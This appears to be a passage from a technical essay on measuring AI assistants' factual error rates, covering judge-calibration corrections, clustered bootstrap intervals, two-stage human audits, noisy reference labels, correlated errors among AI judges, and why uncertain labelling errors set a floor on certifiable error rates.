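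This correction works only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rate on every model's claims. For example, assistant A might be 97% accurate and assistant B 98%, but B writes so tersely that the grader recognises only 92% of its true claims, compared with 95% of A's. The grader then labels 90.56% of B's claims true, and correcting that figure with A's calibration gives B an accuracy of (0.9056 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 94.1%. The audit therefore reports an error rate of 5.9% for B, nearly twice A's 3%, although B's true error rate is only 2%.

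Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this with real models. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers, using Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
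| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

With shared calibration, the corrected estimate was worse than the uncorrected one, and its interval excluded the true value. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The correction divides by J, so it multiplies any mismatch between the models by 1/J. PPI++ got the direction of the lead right, but its interval also missed the true value. Fiedler also shows that PPI++ does not avoid the problem, because it becomes the Rogan–Gladen formula when models share a calibration sample.

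He recommends publishing J for each model, and the difference in J between models, before comparing them. A difference near zero doesn't guarantee that shared calibration is safe. On mathematics questions, the models were almost tied and the intervals for the difference in J included zero, but shared calibration still put Gemma significantly behind. Separate calibration for each model is safer, but it doubles the human work when comparing two models.

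### Resampling by conversation

The calculations so far treat claims as independent draws, which claims from one conversation are not. An assistant that invents a 50 mg dose for the patient in Leeds may build three more statements on it, and a grader that misreads one of them will probably misread the others. The usual adjustment divides the number of claims by

1 + (k − 1) × ρ

where k is the number of claims per conversation and ρ is the correlation between errors within one. With eight claims per conversation and a correlation of 0.2, which is an invented figure, 10,000 claims carry about as much information as 4,200 independent ones, and the interval is about 1.5 times as wide.

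An auditor can avoid estimating ρ by using the bootstrap:

1. Draw conversations at random from the sample, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the claims in each conversation together, with their labels.
3. Do the same for the calibration sample.
4. Recalculate the whole estimate, including the grader's sensitivity and specificity.
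5. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

An auditor comparing two models on the same prompts should sample each prompt together with both replies. Fiedler does this with test questions, because both models tend to get hard questions wrong.

### A two-stage audit

With random sampling, most of the human labels go to claims that are obviously true. A two-stage audit focuses human review on claims that are likely to be false. The example grader checks 10,000 claims, flags 725 and passes 9,275. People then review all 725 flagged claims and a random 1,000 of those that passed.

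Suppose they find that 240 of the flagged claims are false, along with 6 of the 1,000 passed claims they checked. At that rate, about 56 of all 9,275 passed claims are false (6/1,000 × 9,275). The total is about 296 false claims out of 10,000, an error rate of about 3.0%.

The 240 false claims come from a complete review, so all the uncertainty comes from the 6 found by sampling. With 6 false claims in a sample of 1,000, the real share of false claims in the sampled group could be from about 0.2% to 1.3%, which gives an overall 95% interval of roughly 2.6% to 3.6%. The 1,725 reviews cost about $13,000. The same number of reviews on randomly chosen claims would have given an interval of about 2.2% to 3.8%.

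That interval applies only to these 10,000 claims. To extend it to the month's traffic they were drawn from, the auditor has to add sampling error. With the clustering assumed above, the interval becomes roughly 2.3% to 3.8%.

The audit assumes that the reviewers are right. If they mark just 1% of the true claims that passed as false, they report 16 false claims in the sample of 1,000 instead of 6. Each sampled claim represents more than nine claims that passed, so the estimate rises from 3.0% to about 3.9%, above the top of the original interval. The interval around the new estimate would not reveal the reviewers' mistakes, because it reflects only sampling error.

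Having a senior expert recheck the 16 rejected claims would catch the 10 that were wrongly rejected, but none of the false claims that the reviewers accepted. If the expert also checks a random 100 of the 984 accepted claims and finds no errors, up to about 3% of the 984 could still be false, which would add as much as 2.7 percentage points to the error rate.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, developed a method for cases where human labels contain errors. An automatic classifier labels every item, people label a random sample of the items, and an expert reviews a random sample of those. The expert can review a larger share of the items people disagreed on, but every item people labelled, including those they agreed on, must have a known, nonzero chance of review. The method uses the expert's rulings to correct the people's labels, then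 uses the corrected labels to correct the classifier's. In simulations, its confidence intervals were reliable and its typical error was 10% to 17% smaller than with the expert's rulings alone.

The method still needs a final standard for which label is correct. Chew and Williams define the correct label for a subjective item as whatever the expert procedure would decide, and say that anyone who wants objective truth must also assume that the procedure captures it. Lee and colleagues similarly assume that human judgement is the ground truth once people have resolved their disagreements.

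### Why two imperfect raters cannot identify the truth

A second rater's labels alone don't show how often the first rater is wrong, because both may make the same mistakes. Suppose a grader and a reviewer label the same 1,000 claims. Both call 900 true and 20 false, and each calls another 40 false that the other calls true. If they are right whenever they agree, and the grader is right whenever they disagree, 60 claims are false and the error rate is 6%. If they also share a misconception that led both to accept 50 false claims, the error rate is 11%. An auditor who has only the labels can't tell these two cases apart.

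If their mistakes were independent, adding a third rater could allow the true rate to be estimated with the Dawid and Skene method. But Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, proved that with no restriction on the raters' errors, the true rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, however many models vote on however many items. This is because the votes might be unrelated to the truth, in which case they are compatible with any true rate. That remains possible even if we assume that true claims tend to get at least as many "true" votes as false claims do.

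Outside evidence about the raters narrows the range. Suppose separate tests have shown that the example grader's sensitivity is at least 94% and its specificity at least 75%. Since it labels 92.75% of claims true, these bounds put the answers' accuracy rate between 90.3% and 98.7%, or an error rate of 1.3% to 9.7%. This range is wide, but calculating it requires no assumption about how the errors are related.

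Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, use at least three imperfect raters instead of trusted labels. They assume that the raters' errors are independent of one another, given the truth and the measurable features of each text, such as its difficulty. This assumption is weaker than the Dawid and Skene model's because it allows all the raters to do badly on hard texts. With more than three raters, part of the assumption can be tested.

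Recent evidence makes that assumption look doubtful for the best AI graders. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in a test with known verdicts. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, so by the same formula as for claims in a conversation, three judges were worth about 1.4 independent ones. Adjusting for the most obvious explanation, the difficulty of each item as measured by a set of weaker models, hardly changed the correlations between leading models, though a richer description of the texts might explain more of them.

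Ignoring shared errors can also produce false confidence. Hossain and colleagues gave ten weaker judges repeated samples of 100 pairs of answers. When the researchers counted every vote as separate evidence, one set of answers was significantly better in 79% of the samples, compared with 52% when they counted each pair once.

### The argument for a floor

If reference labels contain errors, there may be a limit to how low an error rate anyone can certify, however good the assistant is. The argument has six steps:

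1. An auditor finds out whether a claim is true only through a reference label.
2. Reviewers wrongly condemn some share of true claims. Call it r.
3. A perfect assistant would therefore appear to have an error rate of r.
4. The auditor knows r only to within a range, because measuring it takes more reliable labels, which contain mistakes of their own.
5. To certify a limit, the auditor has to allow for the least favourable value in that range. This is the lowest one, which blames the assistant for most of the errors found.
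6. So the auditor cannot certify a limit much below the gap between r and the lowest value that the evidence supports, and more traffic doesn't reduce that gap.

The algebra is the misclassification formula again, applied to people and written in terms of errors. If e is the real error rate and reviewers accept a share m of the false claims, the rate they find is

f = (1 − m) × e + r × (1 − e)

Suppose reviewers wrongly mark 1% of true claims as false (r = 1%), but the auditor can't rule out that r is zero. Reviewers may also miss up to 20% of false claims (m ≤ 20%). If the assistant makes no errors, the reviewers will still report an error rate of 1%. The auditor has to allow for the possibility that all of those errors are real and are only 80% of the total, so the lowest upper limit on the error rate that the auditor can certify is 1.25%, even with unlimited data. If the auditor can't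 put any limit on m, no certificate is possible, because the reviewers might be missing every false claim.

Step 1 is false for some claims. A computer can confirm the total dose in eight 50 mg tablets, and for such claims the floor is practically zero. Step 2 is hard to dispute, given how often experts have had to correct expert answer keys. The argument depends mostly on step 4. An auditor can measure r with planted claims, this time true ones, but estimating an r of 1% to within a quarter of a percentage point takes about 6,100 of them. The planted claims also have to be as difficult as ordinary ones, because reviewers who never mark a correct sum as false may still do so with a correct statement about a drug interaction. For the claims that are hardest to judge, nobody has a secure answer to plant.

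A known labelling error can be subtracted, so the lowest certifiable limit is set by uncertainty about r rather than by r itself. If planted claims established that r was at least 0.8%, the auditor in the example could subtract that much, and the limit would fall from 1.25% to about 0.25%. A careless team can therefore support a stricter certificate than a careful one if only the careless team's error rate has been measured well.

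Reviewers reject some true claims and accept some false ones, and these errors cancel out only if r × (1 − e) equals m × e, where r is the share of true claims they reject, m is the share of false claims they accept, and e is the real error rate. If r is 1%, reviewers would have to miss about a third of false claims when the real error rate is 3%, and 99% of them when it is 1%. Cancellation therefore becomes less plausible as assistants improve, and an auditor who wanted to rely on it would first have to measure both kinds of mistake.

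A better objection is that labelling errors can distort absolute error rates and still leave the ranking of two assistants correct. Suppose reviewers miss a share m of real errors and wrongly flag a share r of correct answers, and that both shares are the same for each assistant. The measured difference between the assistants' error rates is then (1 − m − r) times the real one, so it is smaller but in the same direction. With m at 20% and r at 1%, assistants with real error rates of 4% and 2% appear to have rates of 4.2% and 2.6%.

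This fails when the mistakes depend on the assistant. If reviewers wrongly mark 3% of the second assistant's true claims as false, perhaps because they distrust its writing style, its apparent error rate becomes 4.5% and the ranking reverses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, because judge and model made the same mistakes. The paper recommends calibrating each pairing of model and judge separately. Even a correct ranking doesn't show whether the better assistant's error rate is below 2%.
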